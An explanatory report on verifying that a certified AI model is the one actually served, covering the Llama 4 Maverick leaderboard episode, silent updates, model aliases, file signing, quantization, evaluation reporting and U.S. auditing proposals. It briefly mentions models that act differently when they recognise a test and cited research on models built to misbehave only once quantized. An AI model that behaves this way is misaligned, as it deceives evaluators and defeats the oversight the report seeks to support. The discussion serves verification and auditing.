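# Can evaluation results be carried over to deployed systems? How to verify that a certified AI model is the one in use

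## What is certified, what is served, and why they can differ

AI evaluation means testing an AI model or product to find out what it can do and how safely it behaves. Developers, outside laboratories and government institutes do much of this testing around the time of release, and customers and regulators rely on the results for months afterwards. In the broad sense, a certificate is a formal or published finding that a system met a stated standard. In some industries certificates are legal approvals, but in AI most are reports, test scores or safety documents with no legal force. Each certificate describes the system as it was during the test. To apply the finding to the service that people use later, someone has to show that the service is the tested system or behaves closely enough like it.

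In April 2025, LMArena, a widely followed ranking of AI models, listed a different version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from the one Meta offered for download. Maverick is a large language model, a system that generates text. Visitors to LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena and later as Arena) pose a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. Meta's announcement of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave Maverick a rating of 1417, which placed it second according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version".

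LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It then added the downloadable version to the ranking. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that this version was 32nd by 12 April. Rating gaps between models on the site are often small, so the thirty-place gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

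The listed and released models clearly differed, but how far Meta broke a rule is less clear. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had committed to listing only models that third parties could access. However, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast quoted by Willison (2025) that his team could easily tune a version of Maverick to top the ranking and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all". Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

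Meanwhile, testers who tried Maverick elsewhere had found it weaker than its rating suggested. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on public implementations that still needed a few days of adjustment. Poor answers can come from a different model, from the software around the right one, or from both, and a user who sees only the answers cannot tell which.

### The parts of a service and who controls them

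At the centre of a language model are its weights, the learned numbers that training produces. A checkpoint is the weights as saved at one moment of training. The weights do nothing until a server loads them, and a commercial service surrounds them with a good deal else:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight.
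- Safety classifiers are separate models that screen what goes in and what comes out.
- Tools let the model act, for example by searching the web or running code.
- Retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the text from which the model answers.
- Routing decides which of several models handles a request.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and money and slightly alters the output.
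- Serving settings fix such things as the longest text the model will accept, how long it may reason and how much chance enters its choice of words.

A model and the software around it can be supplied separately. Meta published two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, as optional additions to its models, so two companies with identical Llama weights may run different screening, or none. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the web search, file reading and safety review from its own app available to other companies, according to the 13 November 2026 entry in its *Change Log*, a public record of releases. Each is an option in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. With the safety option off, the same model answers without that review.

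The setup in which a model is tested can change its score substantially. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the Arc Prize Foundation measured it at 99.9% on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools through which a model works on a task) and at 63% with the standard one. OpenAI also raised the published score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reverting it because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

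The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the deployer builds it into a product or uses it at work. Evaluators test it. Regulators set legal duties and, where the law allows, demand evidence. One firm may be developer, host and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but other companies also hosted Meta's Llama 4. Meta advertised Scout, the smaller model in the family, as able to take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, found that the hosts Groq and Fireworks capped it at 128,000 tokens and Together at 328,000, so a test of Scout at its full advertised length would not have described the service offered by any of the three.

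### Changes to the model, the system and the surface

A service also changes after launch. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort these changes by where they occur. They also built a scorecard of how openly providers report them.

Model-layer changes, such as further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and quantization, alter the weights. Parties other than the developer can make them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host could save memory by serving a model of 70 billion weights to customers who pay for one of 405 billion, or by quantizing the model they asked for. A host with no wish to cheat might also divert requests to a less busy variant when under heavy load. All of these are model substitution if the host does not tell its customers.

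System-layer changes alter the prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing or reasoning budget without changing the weights. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model refuses different requests depending on which host a customer uses.

A provider can serve different versions of a model through its app, website and API. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek upgraded its V4-Flash model in the API but did not change the models in its app or website. Anyone who tested the app that week learned little about the model in the API, and vice versa.

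A silent update is a change at any of these layers that affects users' experience but is not publicly disclosed by the provider. An unannounced change to a safety classifier counts even if the model's weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system around it. For example, a rule that requires a new evaluation only after retraining would not cover the removal of a filter.

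Evaluators sometimes remove the system layer on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports attempts to talk the main model into giving harmful help, made without the classifiers that protect the public service. OpenAI ran these tests to learn whether the model behaves well unaided, so they don't measure the service, which has more protection. For users under 18, by contrast, OpenAI ran the tests with the age-specific protections in place. Because the document covers more than one configuration, a reader who wants to apply a number to the product has to check which configuration produced it.

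### A name that stays while the model changes

Customers call a model by either a snapshot name, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which is a stable product name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. With an alias, customers can get a better model without editing their software.

The model behind a name can change many times. DeepSeek's log shows that the alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten releases in nineteen months. In 2024 these were V2-0517 (May), V2-0628 (June), V2.5 (September), and V2.5-1210 and then V3 (December). In 2025 they were V3-0324 (March), V3.1 (August), V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp (September), and V3.2 (December). In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and said it would retire the name in July. Some of these changes were large. V3 scored 39.6 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students,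 and V3-0324 scored 59.4.

A company that tested its product on deepseek-chat on 1 September 2025 would have tested V3.1. By the end of the month, its customers would have been using V3.2-Exp, after a week on V3.1-Terminus, without any change to the company's code. DeepSeek announced each of these changes, but a certificate issued for "deepseek-chat" would still have covered eleven different models or, on a strict reading, none.

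A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. "deepseek-v4-flash" looks like the name of a snapshot, but DeepSeek began using it for a retrained model in July 2026. In September the company retired that generation and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch.

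### Identity, equivalence and validity

"Is this the model that passed?" can mean several things, and the evidence that settles one of them may be worthless for another.

Identity means that the served artefact is the same as the certified one. Two files of weights are either identical or not, and comparing their hashes can show which. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

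Equivalence asks whether the served system behaves like the tested one within a stated tolerance. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers $y$ given a prompt $x$, so Cai and colleagues express the honest case as an equality between the distribution promised and the distribution served, for all prompts that users are likely to send:

$$P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{promised}}(y \mid x)$$

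Exact equality is stricter than most certificates need. A workable alternative is to require that the average distance between the two distributions, over a chosen set of prompts, stay below a limit. Whether a system passes depends on the distance measure, the prompts and the limit. For example, two systems may respond similarly to questions about school mathematics but differently to requests for medical advice.

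A test result is valid if it predicts behaviour in use, which depends on the test as much as on the system. OpenAI built its hardest safety prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, and it writes that the error rates on them are not representative of average traffic. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a more troubling case of the same problem.

Any of the three can fail while the others hold:

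- Identity alone fails when a host quantizes the weights and the copy stays within the tolerance. The hash no longer matches, but behaviour does, and the old test predicts as well as before.
- Equivalence alone fails when a host runs the certified weights behind a new filter that blocks many medical questions. The weights match and a mathematics score still predicts performance in mathematics, but across all prompts the service no longer behaves like the one tested.
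- Validity alone fails when the provider serves exactly the certified system, which answers the test prompts exactly as before, but the test consisted of short English questions and the users hold long conversations in Swahili.

In the filter example, identity holds but equivalence fails because identity is checked only for the weights. If the certificate had covered the filters too, identity would also have failed. Certifying more of the configuration makes a proof of identity more useful, but ordinary updates will invalidate it more often.

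Matching behaviour cannot prove identity. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short demonstration. A model with weights $\theta$ gives each possible next token $w$ a score, and the server converts the scores into probabilities $P_\theta(w)$. Suppose another model would produce the probabilities $Q(w)$. If the server adds $\log\left(Q(w)/P_\theta(w)\right)$ to each of the first model's scores, the new probabilities are proportional to

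$$P_\theta(w) \cdot \frac{Q(w)}{P_\theta(w)} = Q(w)$$

The only condition is that the first model gives some probability to every token that the second might choose. The first model with the adjustment then produces the same output as the second without it, and no number of questions can tell them apart. This shows only that such a match is possible. To make the adjustment, a host would need to know $Q$ at every step, which generally means running the second model or something as good.

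Failing to find a difference also does not prove equivalence. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the answers of four full-precision models from those of their quantized copies, and the classifiers scored about 50%, no better than chance. This could mean that the copies behaved almost identically or that the method was not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

In the Maverick case identity failed, because the ranked model and the released one were different artefacts, and the fall to 32nd place is good evidence that equivalence failed too. Validity was doubtful even for the version LMArena tested, which dropped from second to fifth when the site corrected for length and formatting, so part of its rating had come from presentation. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. They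 showed that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets an inflated rating, because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. The rating would still be too high if the developer then released the winning variant unchanged, which would satisfy identity. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a competing developer with its own entries in the ranking.

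### Who can check what, and when

Before 5 April 2025, LMArena could study the variant Meta had supplied, but outsiders had no released model to compare it with. After Meta released the weights, anyone could run the model, and the discrepancy became known within days. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have examined only the answers from Meta's own service.

Arena has since tightened its rules for models it scores before release. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, requires the provider to confirm in writing that the early version is identical to the one it intends to release. The score stays preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. If the released model turns out to differ, Arena removes it from the ranking until it has evaluated it again. The written confirmation gives Arena grounds to act, but someone still has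 to notice the difference, and the chance of that varies over a model's life.

| Moment | Who can check what | What remains hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer can compare the tested checkpoint with the release candidate. An evaluator can test the version it receives. | Whether that version is the one the public will get |
| At handover | Developer and host can compare hashes of the weights and go through the agreed settings. An evaluator can join in if it kept a hash of what it tested. | For the deployer, often everything except the model's name |
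| In operation | The host can inspect the whole configuration. Deployers, evaluators and users can compare answers over time. A regulator can demand records where the law gives it that power. | From outside a closed service: weights, system prompt, classifiers and routing |
| At each update | Whoever makes the change knows what changed. Deployers can read the change log and see whether they call a snapshot or an alias. Evaluators can repeat their tests. | Changes that nobody announces, and their effect on anything the tests do not cover |

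## Specifying the certified system

If a certificate names only a product, nobody can use it to check whether the deployed version is the one that was tested. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on whether the certificate covers the model weights alone, the weights with their full configuration, a finished application, or the developer's safety practices. Their choice determines what a reader can conclude from the result and how much the provider can change before the result stops applying.

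### What the certificate can cover

A certificate for the weights alone suits questions about what a model is able to do. Suppose an evaluator switches off every filter, prompts the model as skilfully as possible and finds that it still can't help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. That finding is useful to every host running the same weights, provided nobody retrains them or connects them to much stronger tools. The certificate is also easy to maintain, because the weights are a fixed set of files. But it doesn't cover the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tools or routing, which the provider can change freely. It also doesn't cover changes of harness, like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

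Certifying the full configuration ties the result to a particular service, so a reader can conclude that the model reached a certain score with that service's prompt, filters and settings. But the provider has to document each part, disclose the prompts and filters to the evaluator even if it would prefer to keep them secret, and decide after each update whether the certificate still holds. Each product built on the same model also needs its own certificate.

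An application test measures how well the finished product does its job with the deployer's own data in place. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, announced a scheme of this kind on 14 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, it covers chatbots, summarisation tools and systems that answer from retrieved documents. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, factually consistent, relevant to the context and free of toxic language. It can also assess the quality of summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement, but not a legal approval. According to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, the test covers the model that the customer has adapted and put to use.

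Such a test can show that a bank's chatbot answers the bank's customers correctly, which a test of the underlying model can't. The result doesn't carry over to another bank's chatbot, even one with the same weights. It can also go out of date unnoticed, because an evaluator can score an application without recording which model snapshot it used. If the alias later points to a different snapshot, the deployer has no record to compare it with. BSI also sells tests of models themselves and offers venture capital investors a letter confirming that it has independently tested a company's models (BSI, 2025).

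Certificates for a developer's practices last longest, because a company can replace its model without replacing its procedures. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. In July 2026 BSI published a quality-management standard for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). Such certificates show that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that any particular model passed a test. Certifiers mostly review documents and interview staff, as in the organisation-level audits discussed in the next section.

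Some schemes fall in between, such as another of BSI's October schemes, which assesses how a developer manages the risks of one product. Germany's TÜV testing organisations will offer three separate certificates from 2027, according to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. One covers basic quality and safety requirements, another covers the risks in a specific use, and the third covers properties of the system that have been tested. A buyer who sees only "TÜV-certified" or "BSI-assessed" on a website therefore can't tell what the assessor examined.

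The certificates can also build on one another. A developer could have its weights tested once for dangerous capabilities, and each deployer could then have its application tested for accuracy and cite the earlier result. This works only if a third party can check that both certificates refer to the same weights.

### Hashing and signing the files

A downloadable model is usually a folder. It holds the weights, often split over several files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens that the model reads. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing such folders in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry body called the Coalition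 for Secure AI, goes through the procedure:

1. The signer's software computes a hash of each file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file.
2. The software lists every file with its hash in a manifest.
3. The signer applies a private key, which only the signer holds, to the manifest. This produces a digital signature, which the signer stores in a separate file next to the model.
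4. The recipient uses the matching public key to check that the expected signer produced the signature and that nobody has altered the manifest since.
5. The recipient hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest.

In symbols, with files $f_1, \dots, f_n$ at paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a hash function $H$ and a private key $sk$, the manifest $M$ and the signature $\sigma$ are

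$$M = \big[(p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\big], \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(M)$$

The recipient accepts the model only if $\sigma$ is valid for $M$ and every file $f_i'$ in its own copy satisfies $H(f_i') = H(f_i)$.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the procedure on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. The signed folder passed the check, then failed it after the tester deleted the configuration file but left the weights unchanged. Signing each file separately would have been weaker, because someone could combine validly signed files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer.

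The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a model with their own key. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM email address. Sigstore, an open-source project that supplies signing tools, can tie a signature to the signer's login and record it in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that companies can watch the log for an insider who signs a model in their name. The signer can also leave files out of the manifest. For example, the documentation for Sigstore's signing library, *model_signing*, includes an example that skips the README file. A certificate should list any exclusions because, unlike a missing README, a missing configuration file could matter a good deal.

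Test results can be signed in the same way. CoSAI describes claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where the property can be a benchmark score. An evaluator could sign a statement that the files with a certain hash reached a certain score, and anyone with the files could check that the statement refers to those files. The signature would show who vouched for the score, but not that the score is correct.

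A valid signature therefore shows where a set of files came from and that nobody has changed them since, but not which files a server has loaded. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and its *Model Signature Verification* shows how customers can check one. The customer looks up which version the server software uses, downloads that version and its signature, and verifies the download. This verifies the customer's separate copy, while the software runs a simpler check on its own files. The customer has to look up the version because a model's name doesn't identify it. In the example for Llama 3.1 70B, the version is labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix".

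CoSAI recommends verifying the files immediately before the server loads them into memory. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an early-stage tool that comes close to this on Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of servers. The tool checks the model's signature before a program starts and blocks the program if the check fails, but only for programs the host has labelled for checking. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that developers do sign models, but that enforcing signature checks on the serving side is still manual. One obstacle to verification is size, since large models can exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing them on ordinary processors at every stage is impractical and proposes using graphics processors instead.

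Even if a host checks every file, outsiders have only the host's own report of the result. Those who don't trust the host need attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it has loaded. A later section covers attestation.

### Why a hash of the weights fails after quantization

Suppose a certificate covers a model of 70 billion weights and identifies it by one hash. The developer stores each weight in 16 bits, which takes 140 gigabytes. To halve that, the host converts the weights to 8 bits. A common method divides each weight $w$ in a block by a scale $s$ and keeps the nearest whole number:

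$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}$$

If the largest weight in the block is 1.27, then $s = 0.01$. A weight of 0.2371 becomes 24, which the server reads back as 0.24. The error is at most half of $s$, or 0.005, and the model's answers may hardly change. But the new file contains different bits, so its hash does not match the certified one. A weight of 0.2418 also becomes 24, so nobody can reconstruct the original file from the new one and hash that instead.

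If everyone applies the certificate strictly, it lapses once the host converts the model, even though the service may behave as before. If the host keeps quoting the original hash because it started from the certified files, the certificate appears to cover a model that nobody tested. Comparing hashes can't show whether the host converted the model carefully, converted it badly or replaced it with a different one.

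CoSAI says that whoever quantizes or retrains a model should sign the result as a new model. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record linking the new model to the original. The record would contain the hashes of both models, the conversion method and software, and the size of the error in each layer. Sharif, a company founder, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards but has not adopted this one.

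Such a record would establish where a copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. Small errors in the weights can add up to large changes in behaviour as text passes through dozens of layers. Sharif cites research in which attackers exploited this by preparing models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. It is safest for the evaluator to test the quantized copy that customers will use and for the certificate to list that copy's hash.

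### Reporting which version was tested

A reader also needs to know which version of the model produced each result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop it. For each item, the standard sets a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

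At a minimum, the developer has to name the versions tested, label any that were identical to the deployed one, and state whether each had full or reduced safeguards. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from those of the deployed model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for making this estimate. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark where neither scores near the maximum, or describe the differences in training. Even a short description in words is enough. The estimate is therefore useful as a warning but a poor substitute for testing the final version.

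The developer also has to list the safeguards that were active in each test, such as safety training or content filters, and state whether testers tried to get around them and, for full credit, how hard they tried. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with safeguards to approximate ordinary use, and without them to approximate what a determined attacker might obtain. Removing safeguards does not always raise a model's scores. They cite an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without, possibly because the training that removed them had damaged the model.

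A separate item covers prompts, tools, sampling settings and compute limits. In the sample wording, the test allowed responses twice as long as the deployed service does and gave the model 120 seconds per response instead of 30. Generous limits make sense for finding the most a model can do, but the score doesn't measure how the deployed service performs.

STREAM's sample text identifies the tested version by name and timestamp and states that it is identical to the version released a month later. A hash would let a third party check this. The standard covers only reporting, so a weak test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well.

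Most published evaluation results don't fully specify the system that was tested. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is) or the maximum answer length. They also had to reconcile names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which different sources used for the same model.

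### A worked manifest

The manifest below extends the idea of a signed file list to a whole service. Tern Support 2 is an invented assistant that answers questions and issues refunds for an online shop. Its certificate states that in November 2026 it answered at least 95% of 1,200 test questions correctly and followed the shop's refund policy in at least 999 of 1,000 test conversations. The hashes are invented and shortened; a full SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

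| Component | Hash or version | Allowed without a new evaluation | The certificate lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model folder, 16-bit | `4be1…09d7` | Nothing | The developer retrains the model |
| Served model folder, 8-bit | `c27a…5f10`, with a signed record of its conversion from the original | Moving the same files to other servers | The host serves any other copy |
| System prompt | Template `81d0…e3b2` | New opening hours and holiday notices, in marked fields | Anyone edits the rest of the template |
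| Safety classifiers | Input filter `a94c…7712`, output filter `06fe…b3c8` | Blocking threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 | Either filter changes or stops running |
| Retrieval | Search software 5.2, source list `e55b…20aa` | Edits to help articles that a second employee approves | The shop adds a source, such as a customer forum |
| Tools | Order lookup 3.0, refunds 1.7 | Any refund limit up to £50 | The shop adds a tool or raises the limit above £50 |
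| Routing | Routing rules, version 4 | Transfers to human staff | Any request goes to another model |
| Serving settings | Settings file, version 12 | Temperature from 0 to 0.3; conversations of up to 16,000–32,000 tokens | Any setting leaves its range |
| Serving software | Version 8.4 | Security patches, if the service then passes a 200-question check | The service fails the check or the host installs version 8.5 |
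| Whole service | Manifest signed by the evaluator | Use in the shop's UK chat window | Six months pass, or the shop opens the service to another country |

Listing both model folders solves the quantization problem. The evaluator tested the 8-bit copy, so the results apply to what customers use. The conversion record links that copy to any earlier tests of the original weights. If the host later makes a 4-bit copy, the evaluator can test it and add a row.

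The manifest lists a hash for each file the shop has and a version number for each component it relies on a supplier to provide. A version number is reliable only if the supplier changes it whenever the component changes, as DeepSeek's reuse of a model name showed. If Tern ran on a closed model through an API, the shop would have no weights to hash. It could list only the snapshot name and the host's written promise not to change the model served under that name.

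Each permitted range adds to the testing required. The certificate covers every setting within the range, so the evaluator should at least test both ends. Tern has ranges for the blocking threshold, the temperature and the length of conversations, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations of extremes. Ten such ranges would give 1,024, and the evaluator would have to choose the riskiest to test. Testing only the extremes also assumes that behaviour changes steadily between them. This is plausible for temperature but less so for conversation length, since a model may perform well up to some length and then fail to follow the conversation.

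A shop might try to avoid these judgements by fixing everything. Suppose its staff revise the prompt every two weeks, the host updates the serving software equally often, and a filter and a tool each change once a month. That makes about 1.5 changes a week. If they arrive independently at random, the chance that a certificate with no permitted changes survives a week is

$$e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$$

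and on average it lasts less than five days. If the certificate also fixed the text of help articles, which staff edit every working day, it would last about one day. The shop would then have to pay for constant re-evaluation, postpone security patches to protect its certificate, or get used to running without a valid one. If the permitted ranges absorb fourteen of every fifteen prompt, software, filter and tool changes, the rate falls to 0.1 a week and the certificate lasts ten weeks on average.

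The certificate lasts longer partly because the manifest allows some changes without a check on their effects. Under Tern's manifest, two employees can approve a help article with the wrong returns deadline, and the assistant will repeat the mistake to customers while the certificate remains valid. The shop could reduce that risk by rerunning its returns questions after each edit to those articles, without having the evaluator retest the whole service.

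## Choosing who checks and who oversees the checkers

Customers can trust the evaluator's signature on Tern Support 2's manifest only as much as they can trust the evaluator. That depends on who chose the evaluator, who pays them and whether anyone inspects their work.

### Four arrangements

A developer can check its own systems or hire an auditor. A government can license private auditors and require developers to use them, or it can test the systems itself.

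| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can refuse | Who sees the report | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer checks itself | Developer | The developer, unless a law requires the check | The developer; others see what it publishes or must disclose | Whatever the developer chooses, up to the final checkpoint and all its settings |
| Developer hires an auditor | Developer | Either side, unless a law requires the audit | The developer; others if the contract or a law provides for it | Whatever the contract covers: a model, a product or the company's procedures |
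| State licenses private auditors | Usually the developer | The developer can turn down one auditor but must hire another | The regulator and the developer; sometimes the public, with redactions | Whatever the law and the licence set |
| State tests directly | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The developer if testing is voluntary, otherwise nobody | The agency; others if it publishes | The model or system that the agency obtains |

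A developer can check its own model cheaply and knows it well. It can test every checkpoint, and before release it may be the only party that knows whether the tested checkpoint is the one it will ship. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result and can leave that result out of its report.

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to hide a failure but often sees less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. Developers that open their records usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can also hire a different auditor next time.

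Under licensing, developers can still choose their auditor, but only from an approved list, and the regulator can remove careless auditors from that list. Direct testing by the state removes the commercial tie between developer and auditor, but it requires staff who can test the most advanced models, and those people are scarce and expensive.

### Federal reviews, the White House accord and Illinois

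The United States relies on voluntary arrangements at federal level. Executive Order 14409 set up federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), focused on cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the order a few days before 4 June 2026. The government has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell which version of a model the agencies receive or whether anyone compares it with the version the public gets.

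In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord, also voluntary, with Trump at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it largely consists of measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

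Calling these reviews voluntary may understate what a developer risks by refusing one. Hashim and colleagues write that a Senate bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, a company could formally decline a review but would find it hard to release a model without one. The current arrangement would still lack what a statute normally supplies, such as a fixed scope, a right of appeal and a published standard that customers could check the result against.

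Illinois has gone further than the federal government by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, under its law SB-315. The lawyer Tam explains in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and that New York's frontier law takes effect in January 2027. An annual audit gives customers in Illinois more than a company's own account, but a provider can change its service many times between audits, as DeepSeek did.

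### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed U.S. plan for licensed auditors is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The July text would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. The bill would sort developers into tiers, and each tier would also take on the duties of the tiers below it.

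| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations | A public transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
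| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

The revenue and spending figures include affiliated companies, and a developer must meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company that spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion would be large but not very large, so it would not need a licensed auditor however capable its models were. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the scheme unless Congress amends the law.

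Hosts are mostly outside it too, because the duties fall on companies that train frontier models. A cloud company that only serves another developer's weights would have no duties, and quantizing those weights badly would not make it a frontier developer.

### Compliance audits and continuing assessment

In the yearly audit, a compliance auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, the document explaining how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. These are defined as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute, in specified ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In the licensed assessment, a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), also judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

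Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model on ten questions about biological weapons. If it asks all ten each time, a compliance auditor could report full compliance, but an IVO should object that ten questions are too few.

The compliance auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. However, the developer still decides whom to hire the following year, and the bill does not require it to change auditors after a set period.

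An IVO works continuously and decides how often to report, but it must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold it back from the government. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether it thinks the fixes are adequate. By the thirtieth day, the developer must file its own response with the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. Officials who think the developer has redacted too much can ask for a review.

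The IVO considers risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. No benchmark measures this, so two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions because one expected larger medical benefits. An IVO's report would therefore be very different from Tern's certificate, which states a score on a known set of questions.

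The scheme would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules and would then have to license an IVO. Very large developers could wait up to a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence before engaging one. If each step took as long as the bill allows, the first engagement would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law.

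### Licensing and removing the auditors

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that it was carried out, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

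The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- The IVO lost its independence.
- Its methods became obsolete.
- It failed to meet its legal obligations.
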